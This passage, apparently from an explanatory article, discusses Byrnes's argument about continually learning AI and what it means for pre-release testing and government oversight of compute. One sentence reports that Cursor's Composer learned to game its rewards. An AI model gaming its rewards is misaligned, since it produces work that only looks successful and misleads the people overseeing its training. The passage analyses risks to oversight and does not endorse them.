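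His argument applies most directly to Ineffable's plan. Its implications for LeCun's systems are less clear, because they learn from videos of people but take their goals from a cost function that engineers write. The argument also applies less to today's language models as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training. Cursor's Composer, for example, was first trained on human text but still learned to game its rewards.

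A break in how systems learn would make testing before release less informative. Byrnes notes that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A break in hardware needs would make it harder for governments to see who is building these systems. Governments can find large data centres, but if Byrnes is right about how little computing power his kind of AI would need, tens of thousands of groups could train it. If his critics are right that the first versions will need large clusters, governments could still see who was building them for some time.
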